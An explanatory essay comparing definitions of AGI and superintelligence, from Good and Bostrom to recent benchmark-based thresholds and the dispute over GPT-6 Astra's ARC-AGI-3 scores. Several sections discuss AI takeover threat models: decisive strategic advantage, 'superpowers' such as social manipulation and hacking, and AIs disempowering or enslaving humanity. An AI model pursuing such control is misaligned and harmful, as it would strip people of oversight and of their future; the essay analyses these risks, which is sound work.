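# Defining AGI and superintelligence by what is physically possible, and what the choice of definition does to risk assessment

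## What a definition of AGI or superintelligence has to settle

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence far beyond human ability across nearly all domains. Writers usually place it a step past artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Neither term has an agreed definition. Authors differ on which people an AGI must match and at which tasks. They differ more widely on whether to measure an ASI against the best individual, humanity as a whole, or a limit set by physics.

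These differences affect whether ordinary claims about risk are true. One example is the claim that "a superintelligence could take over the world", where a takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. If a superintelligence is a system better than the best people in almost every field, the claim is an open question, and the answer depends on how much better the system is, what it controls and who opposes it. If a superintelligence is a system that can do everything the laws of physics allow, the claim needs little support, because it requires only that physics allows a takeover. The hard question is then whether anyone could build such a system. If a writer reserves the word for a system strong enough to take control from humanity, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to expect that such a system will ever exist.

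In late 2026, the choice of definition has practical consequences. The strongest AI systems outdo experts at some tasks and fail at others that experts manage, so whether a given system qualifies depends on the definition. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote in 2025, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, that some experts thought AGI was decades away while others thought it had already arrived. Google DeepMind published its own definitions in 2026. Governments and companies now also use the word "superintelligence" in formal documents, including a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act proposed in the US Congress and a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" that six technology companies signed in September.

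### The early definitions

The British statistician Irving John Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity can design better machines than people can, and those machines can design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He put the machine's value to the world at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's value, but he was uncertain whether it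 would be positive or negative.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Nick Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Although these can do things that no individual can, in Bostrom's view they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

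Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom also argues that humanity's fate would come to depend on the machines, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. This argument has to connect cognitive ability to control. Bostrom connects the two with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder dominate the world. An AI with such an advantage might use it to take over. But an AI could also cause a catastrophe without having the advantage or taking over, for instance by destroying humanity and itself in the same attack.

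### Four choices

Anyone who defines AGI or superintelligence makes four choices, often without mentioning all of them. An AI system's job might be to produce a new drug. Someone has to design the molecule, then manufacture it, test it in patients and get doctors to prescribe it.

The most visible choice is whom to compare the system with. It might have to design better molecules than a typical chemist, than the best chemist alive, or than all the world's chemists working together. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that there is no single "human level" to use as the bar, because people differ enormously at any given task and a machine can be far above people in one ability and far below them in another. He therefore defines increasing levels of capability. Full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond the level of top experts, which no human does, and superintelligence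 outperforms collective human expertise. A machine that clearly beat the best specialist in every field, but not the specialists' pooled efforts, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's 1998 definition but only an AGI by Aguirre's.

The standard can also shift within one book. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives his list of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. That standard is much higher than his definition of superintelligence, so a system could meet the definition without having any superpowers.

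A definition also has to settle which tasks a system must do well. A system that designs molecules better than anyone but cannot plan a clinical trial fails any definition that requires ability in "practically every field", yet it may still be dangerous. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines, and would still hold if the machine were bad at poetry. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a version based on programming ability instead of intelligence, in which systems that program better than people build even better programmers, and other reasoning abilities improve along with programming. Whether those abilities would improve is an empirical question. A broad definition excludes a system with such uneven abilities until the weaker ones catch up.

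Definitions leave out resources and time more often than any other choice, and neither Good nor Bostrom mentions them in the definitions above. One of the better-known exchanges about Bostrom's book arose from this omission. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected that running faster only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can, given ten times as long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time is exactly the ability to worry about. Artificial scientists who thought a million times faster than people, and had no other advantage, would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Davis's objection holds only if there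 is no deadline, and a contest for control has deadlines, since the slower side may not get the extra years.

MIRI's figures cover only thinking. A note in the same reply acknowledges that if a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than the speed of thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing the drug takes two years of thought and testing it takes six years of watching patients. Thinking a million times faster cuts the design time to about a minute, but testing still takes six years, so the project takes about six years instead of eight. More generally, if a project needs *T* years of thinking and *E* years of waiting on physical processes, a thinker *s* times faster finishes in *T/s + E* years. However large *s* is, the project can't go more than 1 + *T/E* times as fast, which is 4/3 in this example.

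The formula's weak point is that it treats *E* as fixed. A better designer might predict side effects from theory and need fewer trials. A system indifferent to the law might skip the trials and accept the deaths. How far *E* can shrink depends on biology, institutions and what the system is willing to do, none of which a definition of intelligence covers.

The last choice is whether to define the term by thinking ability or by power over the world. An AI that designs the perfect molecule but has no laboratory has shown great thinking ability and very little power. Davis criticized Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity behind humanity's rise. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and he asked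 whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Fifty years earlier, Good had noted an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people and added that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. He was probably not serious, but his definition allows it, because it refers to intellectual activities and does not require the ability to act on the world.

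MIRI called the assumption that Davis attributed to Bostrom too strong, or else trivial if "intelligence" is defined as a kind of power. It argued that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite being far from omnipotent, and that an AI would need nothing more magical than that. This refutes the charge that Bostrom's argument needs omnipotence, but it does not establish that the gap between AI and people would resemble the one between people and chimpanzees. MIRI's case for that relies largely on the size of AI's hardware advantages, above all speed, and how much speed helps depends on how much of the work consists of thinking. Bostrom himself saw the problem with inferring power from a score. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455 and comments that nobody would know what it could actually do.

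A system's power also depends on the rest of the world, so it can't be inferred from the system's intelligence alone. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. In the comments on Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader offered Cortés and Pizarro as cases of a decisive advantage, since each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the conquests owed much to epidemics and local allies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. He estimated that a 1,000-fold rise in its productivity would leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and a 10,000-fold rise would give it a modest fraction of world output. He thought a decisive advantage plausible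 mainly if capabilities jumped quickly and most of the world did not expect it.

### Three families of definition

Definitions tend to combine the four choices in one of three ways. A human-relative definition, such as Good's, Bostrom's or Aguirre's, sets the threshold by comparison with a person, an expert, a large group of experts or humanity. A limit definition sets the threshold at the most that physics or mathematics allows. A definition by effect is based on what the system brings about, regardless of how it works. Leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, an example Aguirre cites in Keep the Future Human. Defining superintelligence as whatever could take control from humanity is also a definition by effect.

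Each family of definitions requires different evidence. Researchers can test whether an AI designs better drugs than the best chemists by giving both the same problems and comparing the molecules. To test whether it designs the best drug that chemistry permits, they would need to know what that drug is, and repeated wins over chemists would not settle the question. They can learn whether the drug cures people at scale only after people have taken it. For a definition based on takeover, such evidence would come too late to be useful, so anyone who adopts that definition must argue from indirect signs.

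### Physically possible and reachable

Something is physically possible if the laws of physics do not forbid it, whatever resources and time it would take. It is reachable if a particular agent can bring it about within a stated time, given the agent's actual starting knowledge, resources and opponents. A molecule that cures some disease may well be physically possible, meaning that some stable arrangement of atoms would cure it. To reach it within ten years, a given laboratory must also know enough about the disease to recognise the molecule, be able to synthesise it, find patients and avoid being shut down. Everything reachable is physically possible, but showing that something physically possible is also reachable requires further premises about the agent's knowledge, resources, opponents and available time.

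Bostrom drew part of this distinction in 1998. He expected extrapolation from past chip progress to lose its value after about fifteen years, after which forecasters would have to look directly at what is physically feasible. He warned that feasibility studies show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and that even then they do not show when. He is less careful about this in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay that predates the book. There he defines superintelligence relative to humans, as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. He infers that such a system would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people are, and then writes that it could quickly develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies, including medical nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes. The definition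 does imply that the system would be better at inventing, but not that it would develop these technologies quickly, because speed also depends on how long experiments take.

The 2014 book has a similar gap between "direct reach" and "indirect reach". According to *Superintelligence 5*, another summary from the reading group, Bostrom distinguishes minds that are super because they are fast, because they consist of many cooperating parts, or because they think thoughts people in practice cannot. These minds differ in direct reach, the tasks each is especially good at, but have the same indirect reach, since any of them could eventually build the others. Indirect reach doesn't depend on how long this takes, so two drug companies could have the same indirect reach even if only one of them will have a cure this decade.

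Opponents matter as much as time does. In a game of chess, a win for White and a win for Black are both physically possible, but at most one of them will happen. Similarly, two rival AI systems cannot both gain sole control of the world, although physics forbids neither outcome. In his book, Bostrom describes a threshold of capability above which a patient, internally coordinated agent without opponents could take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold appears to be low, and according to *Superintelligence 8* humanity's intelligence is already enough to pass it. So if a definition leaves out rivals and deadlines, even present-day people count as able to take over much of the universe.

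## Definitions that compare machines with people

Anyone can apply a human-relative definition without knowing how capable a machine could become. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzle games, compares machines with ordinary people in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. To compare machines with the best possible play, ARC Prize would have had to find the fewest actions in which any player could learn an unfamiliar game and win it. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for most tasks that matter outside games.

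These definitions also set the threshold at the point where people have something to lose. In Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, how far people still were from the limits of physics made no difference. Similarly, an accountant can lose her job to software only slightly better than she is. If people control the future because they are the most capable agents around, it is useful to have a name for the moment when machines overtake them. A definition based on physical limits would set the threshold much higher, perhaps at a level that machines reach only long after people have lost control.

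### Percentiles and test scores

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate AI systems separately on performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises their scale, which runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (superhuman, outperforming everyone). Level 4, "virtuoso", requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are narrow virtuoso systems, but no general system had reached that level when the paper came out. Because the two ratings are separate, excelling at one game can't compensate for a lack of generality. Morris and colleagues discuss autonomy and risk separately because these also depend on how people deploy a system.

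Ranking an AI by percentile requires a test, and Morris and colleagues left most of the testing to future benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, added a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already scored particular models in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

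| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. The storage tests, for example, check whether a system can remember the gist of a story or keep following a user's correction in later sessions, and both models scored zero. The standard is one person, so a system doesn't need the pooled knowledge of every profession. The standard is still demanding, because a score of 100 requires mastery of all ten areas, which many well-educated adults lack. Physical skills don't count toward the score.

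Critics objected mainly to the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more generally that an arithmetic mean lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would prevent this, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, despite the large difference between them. The choice of average depends on whether a general intelligence may have gaps, which test results can't settle. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile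 along with the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to work around its weaknesses. A model that can't store new memories can reread an entire project's files each time it starts work, and a model that gets facts wrong can look them up. They think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. An employer might reply that people use notebooks and libraries too. The disagreement matters because developers now sell models with software that supplies this kind of memory.

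### Deadlines and paid work

Neither scheme gives much weight to how much time the people in the comparison have for each task. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes time the main variable in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do each task. A one-second AGI must beat them at recognising objects in pictures and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Longer times add harder tasks, such as supervising large projects or writing an operating system. According to the explainer *What is the t-AGI framework?*, a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because most longer projects can be broken down into shorter tasks.

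That inference is doubtful for some kinds of work. In mathematics, finding the right way to divide up a problem is often the hard part, so a machine might prove every step of a fifty-year project if given the steps, yet be unable to discover them itself. An extended version of the framework does not rely on the inference. It defines a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as a system that beats *n* experts working together for time *t*, so anyone who cares about fifty-year projects or large teams can choose *t* and *n* to match.

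OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something people already measure, since wages and prices show which work others value. But the definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations. The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines improve. If an AI did all bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping would make up a smaller share of economic value, and the comparison would shift towards the work people were still paid to do.

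The wording lets informed people disagree about the same system. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed and asked for clearer milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of their definition because, they argue, an iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

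### Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence

All these definitions mainly concern AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed human-relative threshold for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report first released in June and since revised. They set a low bar for AGI, at roughly the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. Because current models already far exceed people at some tasks, the researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects by the time enough of its weaker abilities have caught up for it to qualify.

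This is a much lower bar than Aguirre's, which is the level of top experts. Genewein and colleagues write that a system at expert level in all areas would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. The same machine could therefore be an AGI by Aguirre's definition and more than an AGI by Google DeepMind's.

Under their definition, an ASI must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. This excludes systems that excel in only one domain, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. One ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with large groups of people avoids the need to decide whether the copies are one system or many.

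They then give the threshold some numbers. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010, and it should take at most about a tenth of the time. Groups of this size are comparable to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. With 30,000 experts, the human side puts in

30,000 experts × 10 years = 300,000 expert-years.

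The ASI must produce a better result within one year, so during that year it does the work of at least 300,000 experts, if expert-years simply add up. In Ngo's notation, the ASI is a (10 years, 30,000)-AGI with limits on the machine's time and the people's tools.

However, more experts often can't make up for less time. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, 300,000 experts may get less done in one year than 30,000 would in ten. The time limit is therefore a separate requirement, and sometimes the harder one to meet. As with the drug trials in the earlier example, an ASI can finish a ten-year human project in one year only if the project involves no more than a year of unavoidable waiting. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies and the weather run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. They offer the numbers as an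 illustration, so a sensible reading would exempt such projects. The definition would then cover virtually all tasks that consist mostly of thinking, which is a smaller set than virtually all human activity.

The threshold also lacks much of the testability that makes human-relative definitions attractive. A direct test would require employing 30,000 experts for a decade without any tool invented since 2010, which nobody is going to do. Researchers could instead train a system only on material from before 2010 and see how much of a field's next ten years of progress it could reproduce in one year. This would be an informative but rough comparison, because the field's scientists kept getting better equipment during the decade.

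### A standard that moves

The definition specifies the year 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so any threshold based on human performance rises over time. A system might outperform engineers with the software of 2010 but not engineers with AI assistants, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people may use any tool they can invent. People could then match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and having it do the task, so no system would count as more capable than people.

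The limits of ten years and 2010 technology are meant to close this loophole, based on the judgement that the experts would not have time to build an ASI first. This judgement about AI progress could be wrong. Nobody built an ASI between 2010 and 2020, but there was also no group of tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on nothing else for the whole decade. If such a group could have succeeded, the limits do not close the loophole.

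Fixing the date also has a drawback. People competing with an ASI would have the tools of their own day, including other AI systems. A machine could far outperform a research field from 2010 but only roughly match one from 2030. It would still count as an ASI under the definition, even though people with their tools would not yet have lost their advantage. Updating the date would correct this, but the threshold would move again.

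Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. A chess engine would meet the equivalent standard for chess if letting grandmasters overrule its moves did not improve its results. This could be a much higher bar than outperforming 30,000 experts, because people might still improve an AI's results long after it had surpassed them. The definition also needs no fixed date, since the people in the comparison can use the AI itself.

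The paper sets this definition aside partly because its bar is higher and partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, the paper argues, they would still have to direct it towards results they find useful and worthwhile. This is a fair objection to the definition's name but a weaker one to its test, because whether people can still improve an AI's work is relevant to whether they can check it, which matters to anyone worried about losing control. However, the test doesn't cover who is in charge. An AI might need no human help and still follow human instructions, or it might benefit from human help and take control anyway.

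### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Uneven abilities make all these definitions hard to apply, and in September 2026 this led to a public dispute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted.

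Much of the dispute concerned Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Its games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. On the same day, ARC Prize published both that figure and a second, 62.7%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what tools it can use and what information it keeps between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue them. The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% on the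 second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With these settings, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. OpenAI also says the settings reflect real-world use better and were not designed for the benchmark. The argument has some merit, because people remember what they were just thinking as they play, and ARC Prize did not make its human players start each turn from written notes.

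ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. A common interface also allows fair comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

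TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level using a harness built by Nvidia, though it scores about 30% on the standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes another harness, claims a score of 99.95% with the same model. If these results hold up, a near-perfect score does little to distinguish Astra from a model that does half as well without help.

The 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can do in this kind of game, because companies and criminals will use whatever harness works best. The lower score is a better measure of how well the model manages its own memory in a simple setting. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably regard the extra memory as another capability contortion. But Google DeepMind's definition of ASI covers whole collections of cooperating copies, so excluding the software that makes a system work would be odd.

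Neither score shows that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. On the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is good evidence of efficient learning in these games. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI.

The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's own definition, which concerns paid work. In OpenAI's announcement, Astra, the model that Brockman linked to the arrival of AGI, scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete multi-step business processes. The newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations, which is close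 to the wording of the charter. The article acknowledges that the omission proves nothing by itself. However, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, and Astra ranked significantly below its predecessor.

Google DeepMind's median-person standard is easier to meet. Astra is far better than the median person at mathematics and programming, but it is unclear whether the tasks it does worse still make up enough of cognitive work to keep it from meeting the standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a much stricter, ten-point definition of AGI and thinks Astra meets one or two of the points. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced AGI without defining it. Better measurements of Astra could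 narrow some of these disagreements, but they could not show whether an AGI should match the median person, a well-educated adult or most of the workforce.

### How far above people, and with what effect

Crossing a human-relative threshold shows that a machine has overtaken people, but not by how much. Morris and colleagues' Level 5 includes both a system that is slightly better than the best person at everything and one that is a million times better. Google DeepMind's figure of 300,000 expert-years is also a minimum. Genewein and colleagues place ASI on a continuum that extends up to AIXI, an incomputable ideal agent, but their definition doesn't specify where on that continuum a particular ASI would be.

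Tests designed for people don't help much with this either. Once a model scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark can barely distinguish it from any better model. Counting actions helps only a little, because every game takes some minimum number of moves. Measuring larger advantages requires harder problems. People can easily check the answers to some of these, such as factoring large numbers, even if they could not have found the answers themselves. But they may have to wait years to see whether a machine's plan for running an economy was right.

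The definitions also do not determine what a system could do in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or conduct all of AI research without human help. While people argued over whether Astra was an AGI, OpenAI had already rated its cybersecurity risk "critical", which Axios says means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That rating did not depend on whether Astra could remember a story or do an accountant's job.

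The same gap exists for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues caution that an ASI would not necessarily be able to cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the climate. A system could do 300,000 expert-years of thinking in a year while confined to one closely monitored computer, or while running factories and laboratories on several continents. It would meet the definition in both cases, but its chances of taking over would be very different.

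## Definitions by what is physically possible

Human-relative definitions compare a system with people and set no upper limit on its abilities. A limit definition starts from the upper limit. In its simplest form, it defines a superintelligence as a system that can do everything that is physically possible. Such a system could produce a cure for ageing if one is physically possible, but it could not travel faster than light if that is physically impossible.

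No well-known paper seems to define the term in exactly these words, but several writers come close. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, a short answer for newcomers to AI safety, describes a superintelligent AI as able to do anything people can imagine humanity doing, and more, with the laws of physics as "the only hard limit". *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human brains are not near the limits of what is physically possible and that machines could come near those limits. Both are predictions about what machines could do, which evidence could show to be wrong. Neither requires a machine to reach the limit to count as superintelligent.

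### "Everything" and "nothing more"

The word "everything" means that only the laws of nature limit what the system can do. The definition has to mean that the system could do any one possible task if it chose to, because some tasks exclude each other and no system could do them all. A civilisation might be able to leave Jupiter alone or to take it apart for building material, but it can't do both.

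A definition set at the limits of physics is interesting only if those limits are well above human ability. If Anyone Builds It compares the speed of transistors and neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor switches, one after another, to do the work of one neural signal, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, since 10⁹ / (10² × 10³) = 10⁴. Because the calculation uses hardware that already exists, it gives a lower bound on what physics permits. It leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took many more steps. The calculation is good evidence that brains are far from the physical limit on speed, but it doesn't show how much better the best possible thinking would be than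 human thinking.

"Nothing more" excludes magic, so someone who expects a superintelligence to solve every problem has to accept that some are physically impossible to solve, and a critic can't dismiss the idea as belief in a god. But the clause has to refer to the actual laws of physics, and nobody knows all of them. As *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* points out, Newton's theory of gravity also had extensive support until observations contradicted it and Einstein replaced it. An AI that found a similar flaw in current physics might do things that physicists now consider impossible, such as affecting places that no light signal from it could reach.

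This leaves a loophole, since an enthusiast can defend any claim by appealing to undiscovered physics. The history of physics supports that appeal less than it seems to, because new theories rule out some abilities as well as allowing new ones. Einstein's mechanics, for example, has a maximum speed that Newton's lacked. Physics will probably change again, but that is no reason to expect any particular prohibition to disappear.

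### Technological maturity

A weaker version of the definition requires the ability to do almost everything that is physically possible. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes a state of "technological maturity", in which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum it could feasibly achieve, given enough time and no catastrophe. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build computers that run emulations of whole human brains. It might also have abilities that nobody can yet imagine.

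A civilisation could reach maturity without being able to do everything physics permits, because it only has to come close to the maximum. Nobody knows how high that maximum is. Bostrom gives two lower bounds for how much life the accessible universe could support: 10³⁴ years of human life if people remain biological, and 10⁵⁴ years of experience if minds run on computers. The bounds differ by a factor of 10²⁰ because they are based on different technologies, and he expects much higher figures if civilisations approach the absolute bounds of known physics.

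Bostrom uses maturity to classify disasters. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never becomes mature, and in "flawed realisation" it becomes mature in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. He defines superintelligence relative to humans, not by maturity. He lists superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilisation could create, but by his definition they could exist long before maturity.

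A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The Three AI Pills* (2026) defines both AGI and ASI by technological progress. In these definitions, AIs reach AGI when they could eventually make all the technological progress humanity could in principle make, and more, without needing humanity. They reach ASI at technological maturity. The commenter says that being able to do every job is not enough for ASI and is closer to AGI.

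This definition of AGI does not depend on speed. A society of AIs that could repair its own power stations, design its next generation of chips and keep making discoveries would qualify even if it worked no faster than people. A system that did every present-day job would not qualify if it could not deal with a new kind of fault in its chip factory.

The commenter's definition of AGI is clearly relevant to takeover, because AIs that can't maintain a technological civilisation and adapt it to new problems can't keep one for long after seizing it. The commenter mentions exceptions, in which the AIs employ or enslave people to do the work, or destroy humanity and then fall to ruin themselves. Once AIs reached AGI, they could permanently disempower humanity, possibly decades before anyone built an ASI, so the danger begins well below the physical limit that this view uses to define ASI.

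The definition of ASI is less clear, because maturity is a property of a whole civilisation, including its mines and factories. A newly trained model might have designs for every useful machine that physics allows without having built any. If the definition requires only the designs, a model running on one computer could be an ASI. It would still need a way to obtain the designs, and people learn many facts about materials and living things only by experiment, which requires equipment.

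According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, Bostrom conjectures that civilisation will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological effort doesn't stop. The conjecture has no deadline, so a century without a given technology can't refute it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) asks sceptics about radical technologies whether they doubt that the technologies are feasible at all or only that they will come soon, and whether they expect them still to be missing in two hundred years, or in ten thousand. This is a good reply to anyone who says "never", but someone can agree that a technology will exist in ten thousand years without expecting it this century.

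### Possible tasks in constructor theory

All these definitions depend on what "possible" means. Constructor theory, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed and has developed with Chiara Marletto, defines this strictly. Most physical theories predict what will happen from given starting conditions, whereas constructor theory describes which transformations can and cannot be made to happen, and why.

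A *task* is the transformation of a physical system from one state to another, such as turning blank paper into a printed page. A *constructor* is anything that can cause the transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a printing press does. A task is impossible if some law of physics limits how accurately constructors could perform it. Otherwise it is possible, even if no constructor could ever perform it perfectly.

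The condition about accuracy matters because no real machine is perfect. Every copying machine makes occasional mistakes, but engineers can make them rarer by adding more checks, and no law sets a lowest error rate above zero. Copying a text is therefore a possible task. Turning all the heat from a furnace into useful work is not. If the furnace is at 900 kelvin and its surroundings are at 300 kelvin, the second law of thermodynamics limits the share of heat that any engine can convert to

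1 − 300/900 = 2/3.

A superintelligent engineer might get closer to two-thirds than people do, but could not exceed it.

This account of possibility leaves out the resources a task needs, its deadline and who has to do it, so it matches what "physically possible" means here. It also makes "everything" very demanding, because a task that would use up a galaxy counts as possible, just as printing a page does.

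Constructor theory also raises a problem for any definition of intelligence by what is possible. Physicists and computer scientists have imagined a universal constructor, a machine that could perform any possible task if someone gave it the right program and enough raw material. Genewein and colleagues mention this machine when they note that physics does not permit every logically conceivable arrangement of matter in a finite space with finite energy. A universal constructor would come closer than any mind to doing everything possible. But it need not be intelligent, since it could not cure ageing, for example, unless someone gave it a program for doing so.

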